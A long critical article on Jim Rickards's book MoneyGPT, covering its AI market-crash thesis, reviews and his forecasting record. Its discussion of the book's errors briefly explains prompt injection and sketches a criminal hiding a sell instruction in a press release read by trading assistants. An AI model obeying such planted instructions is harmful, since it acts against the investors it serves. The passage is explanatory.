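# Reception and criticism of Jim Rickards's MoneyGPT

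## What MoneyGPT argues and who its author is

*MoneyGPT: AI and the Threat to the Global Economy* is a short non-fiction book by the American financial writer James Rickards. Portfolio, an imprint of Penguin, published it in November 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Rickards warns that AI systems in finance and defence could make market crashes, bank runs and nuclear stand-offs faster and harder to stop, even if the software has no faults. "GPT" stands for generative pre-trained transformer, a kind of model that produces text by predicting what comes next. Rickards uses the term more loosely, for chatbots in general and for anything a trading firm might build on one.

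### The author

Rickards is a lawyer who worked in banking and hedge funds before he turned to writing. His first book, *Currency Wars*, came out in 2011. He also edits a financial newsletter, *Strategic Intelligence*.

Outside sources support the best-known item on Rickards's CV, his role in the 1998 rescue of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that had nearly collapsed under its debts. According to HuffPost's *Wall Street Vet Involved In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management Bailout*, he negotiated the terms of the $3.6 billion rescue as the fund's top lawyer. The biography from his publisher, Penguin Random House, goes a little further, calling him "the principal negotiator". That description fits the fund's side of the negotiations. According to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, the fund's creditors arranged and financed the deal. Fourteen banks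 and brokerage firms put in the money, and the Federal Reserve brought them together without risking any of its own.

His government work is harder to check. The publisher lists him as an adviser on capital markets to the US intelligence community and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, but the evidence for this is mostly his own biography. The publisher's page also calls him a "former advisor" to the Defense Department in one paragraph and a current one in another. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, confirms his seat on one of its advisory boards on its *James Rickards* page, though the rest of that page repeats the standard biography. Advisory work of this kind leaves little public trace, so the claims may well be true despite the limited evidence.

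### The essay test

*MoneyGPT* (Rickards, 2024) begins with a quick history of the technology and then turns to a test. The magazine *Foreign Policy* had printed two unsigned essays on Russia's annexation of Crimea, one by ChatGPT and one by an undergraduate. Rickards identified ChatGPT's essay from its first sentence, which had two clichés. He gave that essay a C+ and the student's a B.

Rickards thought both essays were wrong because they reflected Western press coverage of the war, which he regards as propaganda. He blamed the training text rather than the model's processing, so by his reasoning a better model trained on the same text would have made the same mistake. He makes a similar argument about markets.

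### Chapter 1: how a market falls

The first chapter, "The End of Markets", starts as fiction. In the opening pages, which the bookseller Ex Libris reproduces, an investor called Nick Mera discusses overnight prices with his AI assistant, Sara, and has it buy $10 million of Treasury notes. Rickards outlined the rest of the plot in two interviews, Financial Sense's *Jim Rickards on MoneyGPT* (2024) and a later one that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. Crooked traders in Mallorca release a fake video of the Federal Reserve chair to profit from the fall in prices. A Chinese cyber unit sees prices dropping, breaks into a large broker's order system and adds sell orders of its own. Neither group knows about the other. By the end, regulators have closed Nick's bank and he has only gold left.

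Rickards's underlying argument, which doesn't depend on the hackers, rests on what economists call the fallacy of composition, in which a move that is smart for one person can be ruinous when everyone makes it. He illustrates this with a stadium crowd. When one spectator stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. Similarly, selling early in a falling market and waiting in cash is sensible for one investor, but if everyone does it, there are no buyers.

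That has been true for centuries, as Rickards says himself. What he thinks AI changes goes roughly like this:

1. Investors hand their decisions to systems with similar algorithms and similar data. This produces crowding, in which many traders or trading systems hold or sell the same things at once. A promotional release in The Manila Times (2025) puts the idea at the centre of the book and names the resulting crash the "AI Doom Loop".
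2. Prices drop, and each system sells to protect its owner before the others get out.
3. The sales push prices lower, which gives every system that still holds shares a fresh reason to sell.
4. The exchange trips a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after prices fall by a set amount. On the New York Stock Exchange, according to Bernhardt and Eckblad, in *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, the halts come at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500 index. A halt gives people time to think. A program with a fixed instruction to sell comes back with the same instruction.
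5. Nobody steps in. The exchange once had specialists, traders with a duty to buy when everyone else was selling, and Rickards says that role is long gone.

An invented example helps show which of these steps matter most. Suppose ten funds own the same basket of shares, the basket trades at 100, and each fund that sells out lowers the price by 2 points. Bad news takes the price to 95. If every fund's rule is to sell at 95 or below, they all sell and the price ends at 75. If instead the first fund sells at 95, the second at 90, and so on down to 50, only the first fund sells and the price stops at 93.

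Circuit breakers don't stop the market from falling when the funds follow the shared rule. The first sale takes the price to 93 and trips the 7 percent halt. Three more sales take it to 87 and trip the 13 percent halt. Four more take it to 79, and the exchange closes for the day with two funds left to sell in the morning.

The example also depends on two assumptions that Rickards passes over quickly. The first is that the funds' rules differ enough. If their thresholds are one point apart (95, 94, 93, down to 86), each round of selling sets off the next, and the price ends at 75, just as it would with identical rules. The second is that there are no buyers. If an investor decides during the first halt that 93 is cheap and buys everything the other nine funds want to sell, the fall ends there.

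The argument therefore depends heavily on whether buyers appear. Rickards told Financial Sense that they won't, because the judgement that it might be time to buy is "almost non programmable". This looks like the weakest step, since an instruction to buy after a 20 percent fall is about as easy to write as an instruction to sell after a 5 percent one. Whether its owner would leave it switched on during a crash is a harder question, because the answer depends on human behaviour.

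### The 1987 precedent

Rickards's historical model is 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent. He blames portfolio insurance, a product meant to limit investors' losses. In his telling, the insurers bought put options, contracts that gain value when prices fall. The firms that sold them the options then shorted stocks (sold borrowed shares) to cover themselves. That pushed prices down further, so the insurers bought more puts.

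The official history describes a different mechanism. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, likens portfolio insurance to buying a put option. The insurers used computer models to cut their exposure as prices fell, usually by selling stock index futures, which was cheaper than trading the shares. A member of a task force that investigated the crash gives the same account in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* and estimates that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares.

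Rickards therefore describes the feedback loop roughly correctly, though he names the wrong instrument. Correcting this slightly strengthens his argument, because a lot of money following similar formulas is closer to what he fears from AI than a chain of option trades would be.

The claim that portfolio insurance caused the crash is a bigger problem. Portfolio insurers made about 40 percent of that day's futures sales, excluding those by market makers, but Carlson also describes rising interest rates, a bad trade deficit figure, a tax bill that hurt takeover stocks, record demands for collateral, and an exchange so overloaded that it reported some trades more than an hour late. At the time, the Securities and Exchange Commission identified several ways in which the insurers' selling could have damaged the market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange concluded that this selling could not by itself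 explain the size of the crash, and the acting head of the futures regulator said the trading records didn't fit the spiral theory.

Carlson's account also bears on the last two steps of the argument. The specialists whose disappearance Rickards regrets were still on the floor in 1987. Many bought heavily on Monday morning until their losses forced them to stop, so a human duty to buy did not prevent the crash. The evidence on halts is mixed. Circuit breakers did not exist yet, but a rumour on Monday that the exchange might close set off more selling. On Tuesday shares began to recover when the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index futures and options, then fell again once the futures markets reopened. Tuesday's events fit Rickards's line that circuit breakers "offer a time-out but not more". The longer rise that afternoon came as people off the trading floor stepped in. Companies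 announced that they would buy back their own shares, after the Federal Reserve had said that morning that it stood ready to supply cash.

### Chapters 2 and 3: banks

In a bank run, which is another example of the stadium problem, many depositors withdraw at once because each fears that the others will. Rickards says a stock market crash is sudden and visible to everyone, while trouble at a bank builds slowly and mostly out of sight until the bank runs short of cash.

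The final stage can now be very quick. Kiyosaki (2024), a personal-finance author and longtime friend of Rickards, summarises this part of the book by saying that depositors once queued in the rain and now tap their phones. The example is Silicon Valley Bank, where Rickards says 97 percent of deposits were uninsured.

AI has a smaller part here than in the first chapter, since phones are enough to speed up a run, but it could add false news. Rickards describes criminals who feed invented stories to social media and press wires, wait for trading systems to process them as real, and profit from positions they took beforehand. A false report that a bank is failing could start a run that causes it to fail.

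### Chapter 4: nuclear war

The fourth chapter covers national security. Rickards discusses the use of AI on the battlefield, in planning sanctions, and as a weapon to destroy a rival's markets, but his main concern is nuclear escalation. He takes his framework from the strategist Herman Kahn, who described an escalation ladder on which each side answers a provocation with a larger one.

His evidence comes from two episodes in 1983. In the first, the Soviet warning system Oko reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the report as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five. In the second, Soviet forces began to prepare for war because they thought a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack. An American general wound the exercise down on his own initiative.

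Rickards says both men used abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for an informed guess from scattered clues. Computers can do deduction, which works from premises, and induction, which works from repeated observations, but he believes they probably can't do abduction. He told Financial Sense that if both sides gave AI a role in launch decisions, they could escalate into a "flash war" too fast for anyone to stop.

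### Chapter 5: what chatbots produce

The last numbered chapter covers censorship, bias and confabulation. Rickards uses "confabulation" for a chatbot's invented statements, which most people call hallucinations. He borrows the word from psychiatry, where it describes a person filling a gap with a made-up story without knowing it is false. One of his examples is a reporter who asked a chatbot for his own biography and got a good one, except for the false claim that he died in 2019. The reporter wrote obituaries, and Rickards supposes that the model added his death because his name appeared beside so many others. Rickards asks what good the tool is if only an expert can catch such inventions. The chapter also contains the political passages that many readers objected to, on topics including COVID and climate change.

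### "Exactly as intended"

Rickards argues that the danger lies in AI that will "function exactly as intended". In a passage that one reader quoted on *MoneyGPT*'s Goodreads page, he applies this argument to each part of the book, beginning with finance: "Systems designed to save investors from losses will amplify them." He blames engineers who don't work with experts in the field, and everyone's failure to allow for fear and panic.

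The thesis concerns harm from systems that work as intended, rather than from bugs. In the invented example above, all ten funds' programs did what their owners wanted, and the harm came from their combined effect. Petrov's story fits the thesis less well because Oko malfunctioned and mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles, though the Soviet doctrine of launching on warning would have worked as intended that night.

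Rickards is not worried about superintelligence either, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggests that the greatest danger may come from ordinary systems already in use, and in his conclusion he argues that superintelligence will not arrive at all. He told an interviewer, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that his editor always insists on a happy ending. His market argument would hold even if he were wrong about superintelligence, since a selling rule can be one line long. But that raises the question of how much AI adds to a danger that computers could already produce in 1987. Rickards's answer is speed and the number of decisions that people no longer make themselves.

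### What he recommends

Rickards advises keeping AI out of the chain of decisions that leads to a nuclear launch. For stock markets, he proposes what he calls tapping the brakes. After a certain fall, the exchange would carry out only half of each sell order and queue the rest. After a larger fall, it would carry out only a tenth. In the ten-fund example, each exit would at first cause a fall of 1 point instead of 2, and trading would continue, so buyers could still see a price. However, the queued shares would still be for sale, and the scheme, like a halt, works only if buyers come. Rickards calls it imperfect but better than the present system.

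Rickards's advice to investors is more familiar. He recommends holding about 10 percent in physical gold and spreading the rest over cash, Treasury notes, property and some stocks, because fifty different stocks can all fall together. *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Altucher's write-up of a podcast conversation with Rickards, also mentions silver and land as assets that a failure of AI-driven systems would not affect.

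## How reviewers and readers judged the book

Professional critics wrote very little about *MoneyGPT*. Most published opinion comes from people who interviewed Rickards and from readers on the book-rating site Goodreads.

### Press notices

The book's best press notice came from the Financial Times, in a round-up headed "Best New Books on Economics". Penguin's Australian page for the book prints two sentences from it. The reviewer writes that Rickards "convincingly argues" that the greatest danger is AI that works as intended, and sees "a powerful case for better guardrails and limits" on how people outsource decisions. The original notice is hard to trace, so its author and length are unclear. The version that circulates is the publisher's shortened quotation, in which an ellipsis between the two sentences may have replaced reservations. According to the biography on the same page, Rickards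 has also written opinion pieces for the paper. Despite that weak tie, the notice is the most independent praise the book received.

Rickards's warning could easily convince a reviewer because it depends only on programs obeying their owners. Many other warnings about AI require the software to break or turn on its makers, and a sceptic can reject them by doubting that either will happen. People can also act on Rickards's warning now, since a bank or a defence ministry can decide which choices to hand to software without first settling how clever the software will become.

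Some of the best support for this view comes from readers who disliked other parts of the book. One Goodreads reviewer rejected some of Rickards's assumptions and had read better books on the subject, but still found the economic scenario "terrifyingly plausible". Another thought he came too close to the Trump administration's politics, but was convinced by his case for keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

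Forbes's praise for the book is weaker than the publisher's page suggests. Penguin Random House Canada heads the page with "Essential reading", credited to Forbes. The phrase appears to come from a three-sentence entry in a list of books. *Book Bits* (2024), The Capital Spectator's column on new titles, reprinted the entry four days after publication. The entry would suit almost any business book about AI, and it recommends this one as "essential reading for leaders" who want to protect their businesses from AI-related risks. This is odd, because Rickards writes mainly for investors and has little to offer a chief executive.

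Neither Publishers Weekly nor Kirkus, the two main American trade reviewers, seems to have reviewed the book. Publishers Weekly's *Fall 2024 Adult Preview* (2024) gave it one sentence on a longlist of business titles, five months before it came out. Kirkus had reviewed some of Rickards's earlier books and called the previous one, *Sold Out*, "alarming but not alarmist" (Kirkus Reviews, 2022). The press praise at the front of the British edition of *MoneyGPT* is for older books.

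### A friend and several hosts

Robert Kiyosaki, Rickards's longtime friend, praised the book much more strongly than any critic did. Rickards had sent him an advance copy, and Kiyosaki wrote in October 2024 that he had "preached about it to anyone who would listen". He planned a study group of a hundred people through Rich Dad, his financial-education brand, and Rickards agreed to join it by video to take questions. Kiyosaki's enthusiasm seems sincere, but he was helping a friend sell a book, and he described his own article as a "call to action".

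Kiyosaki's one useful illustration is March 2020, when the stock market fell by about 30 percent in a month. Some people sold everything, but a few contrarians bought back in at the right time. He asks readers to imagine the same month with AI controlling the whole market and no contrarians. He again assumes there would be no buyers, and gives no more evidence for this than Rickards does.

Kiyosaki called the book the "MOST IMPORTANT BOOK TODAY" and said Rickards's prediction meant that Bitcoin might pass $500,000 in 2025, according to *Money GPT*, a page of endorsements on Books Recommended By. Bitcoin stayed far below that price. Kiyosaki didn't explain how a warning about AI-driven crashes led to a Bitcoin price target, and Rickards shouldn't be blamed for the forecast.

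The interviews were mostly publicity as well. Adam Taggart (2024), who runs the investment channel Thoughtful Money, posted his on publication day for paying subscribers. His introduction uses the publisher's wording to describe Rickards as a "Wall Street veteran and former advisor to the Department of Defense". Marr, in *AI And The Threat To The Global Economy*, promised listeners an "eye-opening interview" on whether AI could cause a market crash or a nuclear war. Marr also writes a column for Forbes, though there is no sign that he wrote the list entry. Financial Sense's *How AI May Escalate Geopolitical Conflicts*, a write-up of another launch interview, calls the book "a sobering analysis". Of these people, only Kiyosaki has declared a friendship with Rickards, but hosts who invite an author on to discuss a new book rarely criticize it.

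James Altucher's podcast was a partial exception. This conversation was friendly too, as Rickards had been on the show only a few weeks earlier, but Altucher is very optimistic about AI and had clearly thought about how the book was put together. In *Jim Rickards*, Altucher (2024) told Rickards that he seemed to have started writing about money and risks in the financial system, and that AI had then become the book's main subject. "Well, that's true," Rickards replied. He added that he had kept to finance and national security because those were his fields, and that the book "does not bash AI".

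The conversation was less useful for checking technical claims. Altucher credited the recent leap in language software to generative adversarial networks, a technique best known for producing images. Rickards told him he was "exactly right", perhaps meaning the general point about progress. The book's introduction correctly credits a different design, the Transformer.

### The Goodreads ratings

By February 2026, 178 people had rated MoneyGPT on Goodreads. Fifty-eight gave it five stars, 36 gave four, 42 gave three, 27 gave two and 15 gave one. The mean rating was about 3.5 and the median was 4.

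We can't infer from these figures what readers in general thought, because the 178 raters weren't a random sample of everyone who read the book. They chose to read it and then chose to rate it. The small number of ratings is a fairly minor problem. With a random sample of that size, the average for all readers would probably be between 3.3 and 3.7.

An invented example shows how much the choice to post a rating can skew a book's ratings. Suppose 1,000 people read a book, and 700 think it deserves three stars, 200 think five and 100 think one. If 10% of the three-star readers and 30% of the others post a rating, the site will show 70 three-star ratings, 60 five-star ratings and 30 one-star ratings. The five-star readers are a fifth of all readers but more than a third of those who post ratings. The average rises from 3.2 to about 3.4, and opinion looks far more divided than it is.

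Reader reviews of *MoneyGPT* could be skewed in either direction. Several reviewers were long-standing followers, including one who had read Rickards for two decades and titled the review "Life saving!!!!!" Such readers tend to buy his books and like them, but readers annoyed by the political passages had a strong reason to return to leave one star. Even some followers were lukewarm. One preferred the older, longer books, and another called this one "more academic and meandering" than expected.

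The 30 written reviews are more useful than the average, because they give reasons that other people can check against the book.

### Drift and sourcing

Several reviewers complained that Rickards strayed from his subject. One, who gave two stars, said the book soon turned into "a laundry list of trite worries about AI", and guessed that the fictional opening came from a spy thriller that Rickards couldn't sell. Another enjoyed the early material on financial products but lost patience when the book became more speculative. A third called it essential reading for anyone tired of AI hype, but still thought the nuclear section was too long.

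The complaint is partly fair. According to its subtitle, the book is about the global economy, and three of the five chapters are about finance. The nuclear chapter is off that topic, but its inclusion makes sense because it applies the same argument to a different kind of crisis. Chapter 5 is harder to defend because it is about whether chatbots' output is true and whose opinions it reflects, which has little to do with how a market falls. Altucher's guess about how Rickards came to write the book would explain the loose fit.

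Readers disagreed about the sourcing. One Goodreads reviewer found "little to no support or evidence" for Rickards's claims before the conclusion, and another said the book's political theories had very little support. But a third called the book "well-footnoted", and two customers on the reseller Desertcart's page praised the notes and sources, which one said ran to 24 pages. All five reviews on that page are favourable and the reseller hides the customers' names, so they are weak evidence of general opinion. But the page count is easy to check, and even a careless reader is unlikely to have invented it.

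Both sides may be right, since a book can cite many sources and still give none for its most disputed claims. Pedro Fragoso, a Goodreads reviewer who liked the book, quoted a long passage on COVID. In it, Rickards quotes the conclusion of a review of mask trials. He also writes that new data show higher mortality from mRNA vaccines, but he names no study in the passage for this much more serious claim.

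### The political passages

Reviewers complained most often about politics. About a dozen of the written reviews criticize Rickards's political views or taste for conspiracy theories as a flaw or distraction. One reader said the book took "a hard RIGHT turn in Chapter 5". Another decided near the end that the author was an "anti Vax, climate denying crackpot" and stopped trusting him as a source. A third said the middle chapters might have come from an AI trained on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

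The passages are as partisan as these readers suggest. In his introduction, Rickards accuses Google and Meta of spending a decade "promoting false narratives about COVID, climate change, and politics". He writes that most of the recent "so-called disinformation" turned out to be correct. In the COVID passage that Fragoso copied, he calls the mRNA vaccines "experimental gene-modification therapies". The vaccines don't modify anyone's genes, though he is right that they didn't stop the Omicron variant from spreading.

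Other readers liked the same pages. Fragoso wrote that Rickards "goes totally mask-off on his worldview", loved the provocations and warned that they might upset people. Another reviewer was pleased that a few paragraphs gave what he considered the facts about climate. A third called chapter 5 "worth its weight in gold", though the lines he picked out contain no party politics. In them, Rickards tells readers to treat chatbots like old newspapers, as sometimes useful sources with all the usual biases and lies.

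One passage in the chapter is stronger than the rest because it describes a real failure that Google admitted. In February 2024 a reporter asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a picture of a pope and got an Asian woman and a black man in papal robes. Requests for Vikings and America's founders went wrong in similar ways, and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Rickards says the software "worked exactly as programmed" because it was rewriting users' requests to meet a diversity target that staff had set. Even a reader who doesn't object to the target can see that the instruction produced absurd results because nobody had thought about where it shouldn't apply, which is close to Rickards's main thesis.

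Rickards's politics damages some of the book's arguments more than others. One early Goodreads reviewer accused him of *petitio principii*, assuming what he has to prove, and said that readers who don't share his politics would struggle to accept his premises. This is a good objection to the essay test, where Rickards marked both essays down for leaving out Western provocation of Russia. Readers who think Russia started the war for its own reasons will think the essays got the main point right, so the test gives them no evidence about training data.

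The objection doesn't weaken the crowding argument, because a thousand trading programs that rely on the same newspapers may all sell together whether or not the newspapers are accurate.

### Errors about AI

The same early reviewer made the sharpest technical criticism, saying that modern computer systems were "clearly beyond Mr. Rickards' understanding". Few others raised this point, but readers can easily check it against the book's introduction, which explains the technology.

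Rickards isn't a complete outsider. He told Altucher that he had built models for the CIA that looked for signs of terrorist attacks in market data. But he makes several mistakes about language models:

- **The launch.** Rickards writes that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months with "the new GPT-4 model" behind it. ChatGPT started in November 2022 with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, after those two months were over. This wasn't a stray typo. The publisher's sales copy and Kiyosaki's article contain the same mistake, and Rickards repeated it on Altucher's podcast, where the figure had grown to 200 million downloads in about 90 days.
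- **The size.** He says GPT-4 is "one thousand times larger than GPT-3". In the same paragraph he gives GPT-3 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-4 an estimated 1.7 trillion. That makes GPT-4 about ten times larger. His figure for GPT-2 is 1.5 billion, and 1.7 trillion is roughly a thousand times that, so he may simply have compared the wrong two models.
- **The vocabulary.** He explains the size of a large language model as the volume of text it can train on. The term refers to the model itself. He also says that "attention", in the title of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, refers to a model's ability to learn without rigid rules. It is a calculation that scores how relevant the other words in a passage are to the word being processed. He does correctly explain the main advantage of the design, which is that it can process many words at once.
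- **Prompt injection.** This is his name for what Gemini did with requests for pictures. Computer-security specialists normally use it for an attack, in which someone plants instructions in a prompt, or in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its proper instructions. Google was changing prompts in its own product, which is better described as prompt rewriting.

The reviewer was right that Rickards has a weak understanding of the technology, so the book is a poor choice for readers who want to learn how language models work.

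### What the errors do to the argument

Most of these mistakes don't affect the argument about crowding. Ten funds with the same instruction to sell will push a price down just as far whether GPT-4 came out in 2022 or 2023, and whether it is ten times the size of GPT-3 or a thousand. One Desertcart customer restated the argument without technical detail. The customer wrote that the world won't change much if a few people let a computer trade for them, but that if everybody does, the systems will make much the same decisions, too quickly for a person to step in.

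One mistake is more closely tied to the book's argument. In his warning about criminals who plant false news, Rickards says that "parameterization" will make trading systems give too much weight to the newest or most striking text. A model's parameters are normally fixed once training ends, so a story published this morning doesn't change them. A trading system would receive the story as part of its input. The danger remains, because a system could still sell in response to a fake report. Prompt injection in its usual sense would have been a better example. A criminal could hide an instruction to sell inside a press release that trading assistants would process.

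The harder problem is whether the systems are as similar as the argument requires. In his own article about the conversation, Altucher reports Rickards's view as "these models are all the same", and another Desertcart customer says that AIs all learn from the same data. Even if that were true, two funds could give the same model different holdings, time limits and instructions about losses, and one might then buy what the other sells. Conversely, two unrelated models with the same loss limit may sell at the same moment. Finding out which is more common would take evidence about how trading systems behave, which Rickards wouldn't get by correcting every error in his introduction.

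The early reviewer also objected that many of the disasters in the book "hinge on factors present long before the emergence of generative AI". This objection is more damaging than the wrong dates, and the 1987 crash supports it. Crowding is still a danger, but it may be less new than Rickards suggests.

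## Rickards's forecasting record and the charge of alarmism

Rickards could be right about crowding and still be poor at predicting when a crash will come. His newsletter publisher, Paradigm Press, has named several dates, and he has made forecasts about gold for years, so readers can check the record.

### The warning for 11 April 2025

On 23 January 2025, ten weeks after the book came out, Paradigm Press (2025) named 11 April in a press release as a "critical date" when an "AI Doom Loop" could set off a historic collapse. It warned of a 20 percent fall within two hours, followed by another 20 percent.

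The date seems to come only from the promotion. Rickards gives no date for a crash in the book's introduction, and he sets the fictional crash in chapter 1 on 2 December of an unnamed year. But Paradigm presented the date and the size of the fall alongside the book, so a reader could easily have thought the book forecast both.

Paradigm didn't explain why it chose 11 April. Headlines on Fortune's *Jamie Dimon* page show that JPMorgan reported its earnings that day, and the release had named a JPMorgan tool, Moneyball, as an example of "unsupervised AI trading systems". The earnings may be the reason, though this is a guess.

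Moneyball was a poor example. Ma (2024), in *JPMorgan will play more 'Moneyball'*, describes a pilot tool that shows portfolio managers how they and the market behaved in similar conditions, to help them correct for their own biases. It could, for example, help them avoid selling successful shares too soon. If many managers took the same advice, they could still crowd into the same trades, but the tool doesn't trade by itself.

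Paradigm got the day wrong. The S&P 500 rose 1.8 percent on 11 April to 5,363.36, according to KOB's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 4/11/2025* (2025). Paradigm was closer on the month, because shares had fallen steeply in early April. The index's lowest close, 4,982.77 on 8 April, was about 19 percent below February's record. Anyone who sold on the day of the press release could have bought back on 11 April for about 12 percent less, a gain even if the reasoning behind the sale was wrong.

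The forecast was wrong about the size of the fall too. Two 20 percent falls in a row would have cut the index by 36 percent, from 5,268 the day before to about 3,370. The largest one-day fall that April was about 6 percent, too small to trigger even the first trading halt. The forecast also fits badly with the exchange's rules, which close the market for the rest of the day after a 20 percent fall. Because 11 April was a Friday, the second fall could not have happened until Monday.

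Reporters at the time blamed the decline on President Trump's tariffs. Shares had been falling for weeks by 21 March, when the S&P 500 closed at 5,667.56, according to KSTP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 3/21/2025* (2025). Prices then swung as investors alternately feared the trade war and hoped Trump would relent. Daily market reports can't rule out that automated selling made the worst days worse. But Rickards's loop requires buyers to stay away, and they came back quickly. By 9 May the index had returned to 5,659.91, less than 8 points below its 21 March close, according to WNYT's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 5/9/2025* (2025).

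Investors who sold on 11 April and waited for the second fall did badly. The index closed at 7,764.70 on 21 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026). That was about 45 percent above its level on 11 April.

### Gold at $10,000 and $27,000

Some of the gold prices Rickards gives are market predictions. Others are what an ounce would have to cost if governments returned to a gold standard, under which people can exchange money for gold at a fixed rate. The two are easy to confuse, partly because he has used $10,000 for both.

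He explained the gold-standard version to Nicholas in *Jim Rickards says world is unprepared for next financial crisis*, an interview from the second half of 2019, when gold cost about $1,500 an ounce. He set no date for this forecast. He took the combined money supply of China, the United States, Japan and Europe, about $24 trillion, and assumed that gold should back 40 percent of it. He divided that share by the 33,000 tonnes of gold he counted outside private hands and got about $10,000 an ounce, though the calculation actually gives a little over $9,000. At $1,500 an ounce, he said, the same gold would support less than half the existing money.

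In the same interview he also applied the percentage gains of two earlier gold booms to the current one and got a gold price of more than $14,000. That is a market forecast, and a weak one, because it relies on two cases and assumes the third will resemble them.

The $27,000 figure comes from May 2024 and uses the first method with different inputs. According to FXStreet's *Could we see $27,000 Gold?*, Rickards counted only the US money supply, measured as M1 ($17.9 trillion), and only the Treasury's 261.5 million ounces of gold. With 40 percent backing, the price is $27,533 an ounce. M1 had more than tripled in 2020, largely because the Federal Reserve began counting savings accounts in it. A backing of 20 percent would halve the price. The calculation therefore depends heavily on choices a government would have to make.

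Rickards conceded that central bankers did not want a gold standard, but said that a collapse of confidence in paper money might force them to adopt one. Mike Maharrey writes in the article that Rickards thought a gold price of $27,533 was possible "by 2026", but that date does not appear in his quotations from Rickards. Counting the figure as a failed prediction would be unfair, because the condition attached to it was never met.

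The third forecast does have a deadline. In December 2025 Rickards said he could "easily see" gold at $10,000 and would not be surprised if it got there before the end of 2026. The interviewer Michelle Makori read this back to him in February 2026, when gold was at about $5,100. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he went beyond the cautious "It would not surprise me" and added that "it's going to happen", and faster than people realised.

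He reasoned that people think in steps of $1,000, and each step is a smaller percentage rise than the last. Going from $9,000 to $10,000, for example, takes a rise of only 11 percent. The percentages do shrink, but the five steps from $5,000 to $10,000 still amount to a doubling, and nobody gains a new reason to buy because the next step is a smaller percentage. He also told Makori that central bank buying limited how far the price could fall, though he offered no guarantees.

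Gold had already peaked. Futures reached a record $5,318.40 on 29 January 2026 and ended November at $3,637.70, about 32 percent lower, according to Morningstar's *Comex Gold Ends the Month 6.38% Lower at $3637.70* (2026). On 3 December an ounce for immediate delivery cost about $3,733, according to Kitco News' *Gold and silver rally as weak services hiring offsets resilient U.S. growth* (2026). The price would have to rise about 168 percent in four weeks to reach $10,000 by the end of the year.

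November also fit poorly with Rickards's description of gold as "the everything hedge". *Gold risks falling into the low $3,000s* (Christensen, 2026) quotes an analyst who called it gold's worst month since 2016 and said that investors had sold gold to cover losses on shares. One month is little evidence of how gold protects savings over decades, but a hedge against a stock market crash should help in a month like that.

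Rickards was right about the direction of gold prices. He said in 2019 that the rise in gold would "run for years", and even after the recent fall an ounce costs about two and a half times what it did then. The S&P 500, which he was warning readers about, has returned about as much over the same period.

### Kirkus on the earlier books

The trade reviewer Kirkus has commented on Rickards's alarmism for a decade. In its review of *The Road to Ruin*, Kirkus Reviews (2016) wrote that Rickards "has been crying Ragnarök for a long time" and that "the conspiracy theory stuff never goes away". Rickards argued in the book that elites planned to lock down the financial system in the next crisis and shut people out of their money. The reviewer preferred the parts on complexity theory and psychology, and found "food for thought for the calm investor".

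Kirkus Reviews (2019) was friendlier to *Aftermath*, calling its views "a touch alarmist" but its advice "largely sound and well defended". In that book, Rickards called the coming crisis "as predictable as spring rain". He also warned about investors' reliance on algorithms and "robo-advisers" five years before *MoneyGPT*, so he didn't invent this worry to profit from the excitement over ChatGPT.

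Kirkus Reviews (2020) called *The New Great Depression* "a blend of alarmism, intrigue, and solid financial advice". According to the reviewer, Rickards set out to show that the American economy was crashing and wouldn't recover for decades. Output was back above its pre-pandemic level by mid-2021.

All three reviewers distrusted Rickards's predictions but mostly liked his investment advice. These views are consistent because spreading savings across gold, cash, property and Treasury notes can be sensible whether or not a crash is near.

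### The successes his publisher claims

Paradigm answers the charge of alarmism mainly by saying that Rickards predicted the 2008 financial crisis, Trump's victory in 2016 and the economic damage from COVID. Evidence from the time that he made these predictions is hard to find, and Paradigm's account of 2008 keeps changing.

*Jim Rickards Warns Retirement Savers* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), a Paradigm release from April, says he warned of the housing collapse three weeks before Lehman Brothers failed. By then American house prices had been falling for about two years. *One Consulting Firm Just Put a Number on the Risk* (Paradigm Press, 2026), from June, says he gave formal testimony to the Treasury in 2007. Another release about the same presentation, *A Former CIA Advisor Just Issued a New Warning About July 29th*, says he warned intelligence officials in 2006 and testified to Congress in 2007.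 These claims could all be true, but a transcript of the 2007 testimony would be the obvious proof, and Paradigm's releases differ on whether he gave it to the Treasury or to Congress.

The COVID claim is vaguer, because Paradigm's January 2025 release gave no date for the prediction. The subtitle of GlobeNewswire's *The Doctor Who Sees the X-Ray Before the Patient Feels the Pain* (2026) credits Rickards with predicting "the Last Two Market Crashes". American shares peaked on 19 February 2020, so a market warning he published before then would count in his favour. The election call would deserve some credit if he made it publicly beforehand, since most forecasters expected Trump to lose, but it is little evidence of whether he can predict a crash.

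The 2019 interview with Nicholas is a better test, because Rickards gave it before the events and nobody picked it out later to sell a newsletter. He said a crisis was coming and the world was unprepared for it, and markets crashed within months. He was much less accurate about what would follow. "They'll close exchanges, close banks, close ATMs, freeze accounts," he said. Exchanges halted trading several times in March 2020, but briefly. On 12 March, People's Pundit Daily (2020) expected trading to resume at about 9:50 that morning. Banks stayed open. Rickards had also asked, as if the idea were absurd, whether the Federal Reserve would expand its balance sheet to $5 trillion or $6 trillion, and the balance sheet had passed $7 trillion by June 2020.

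### Why undated warnings are hard to score

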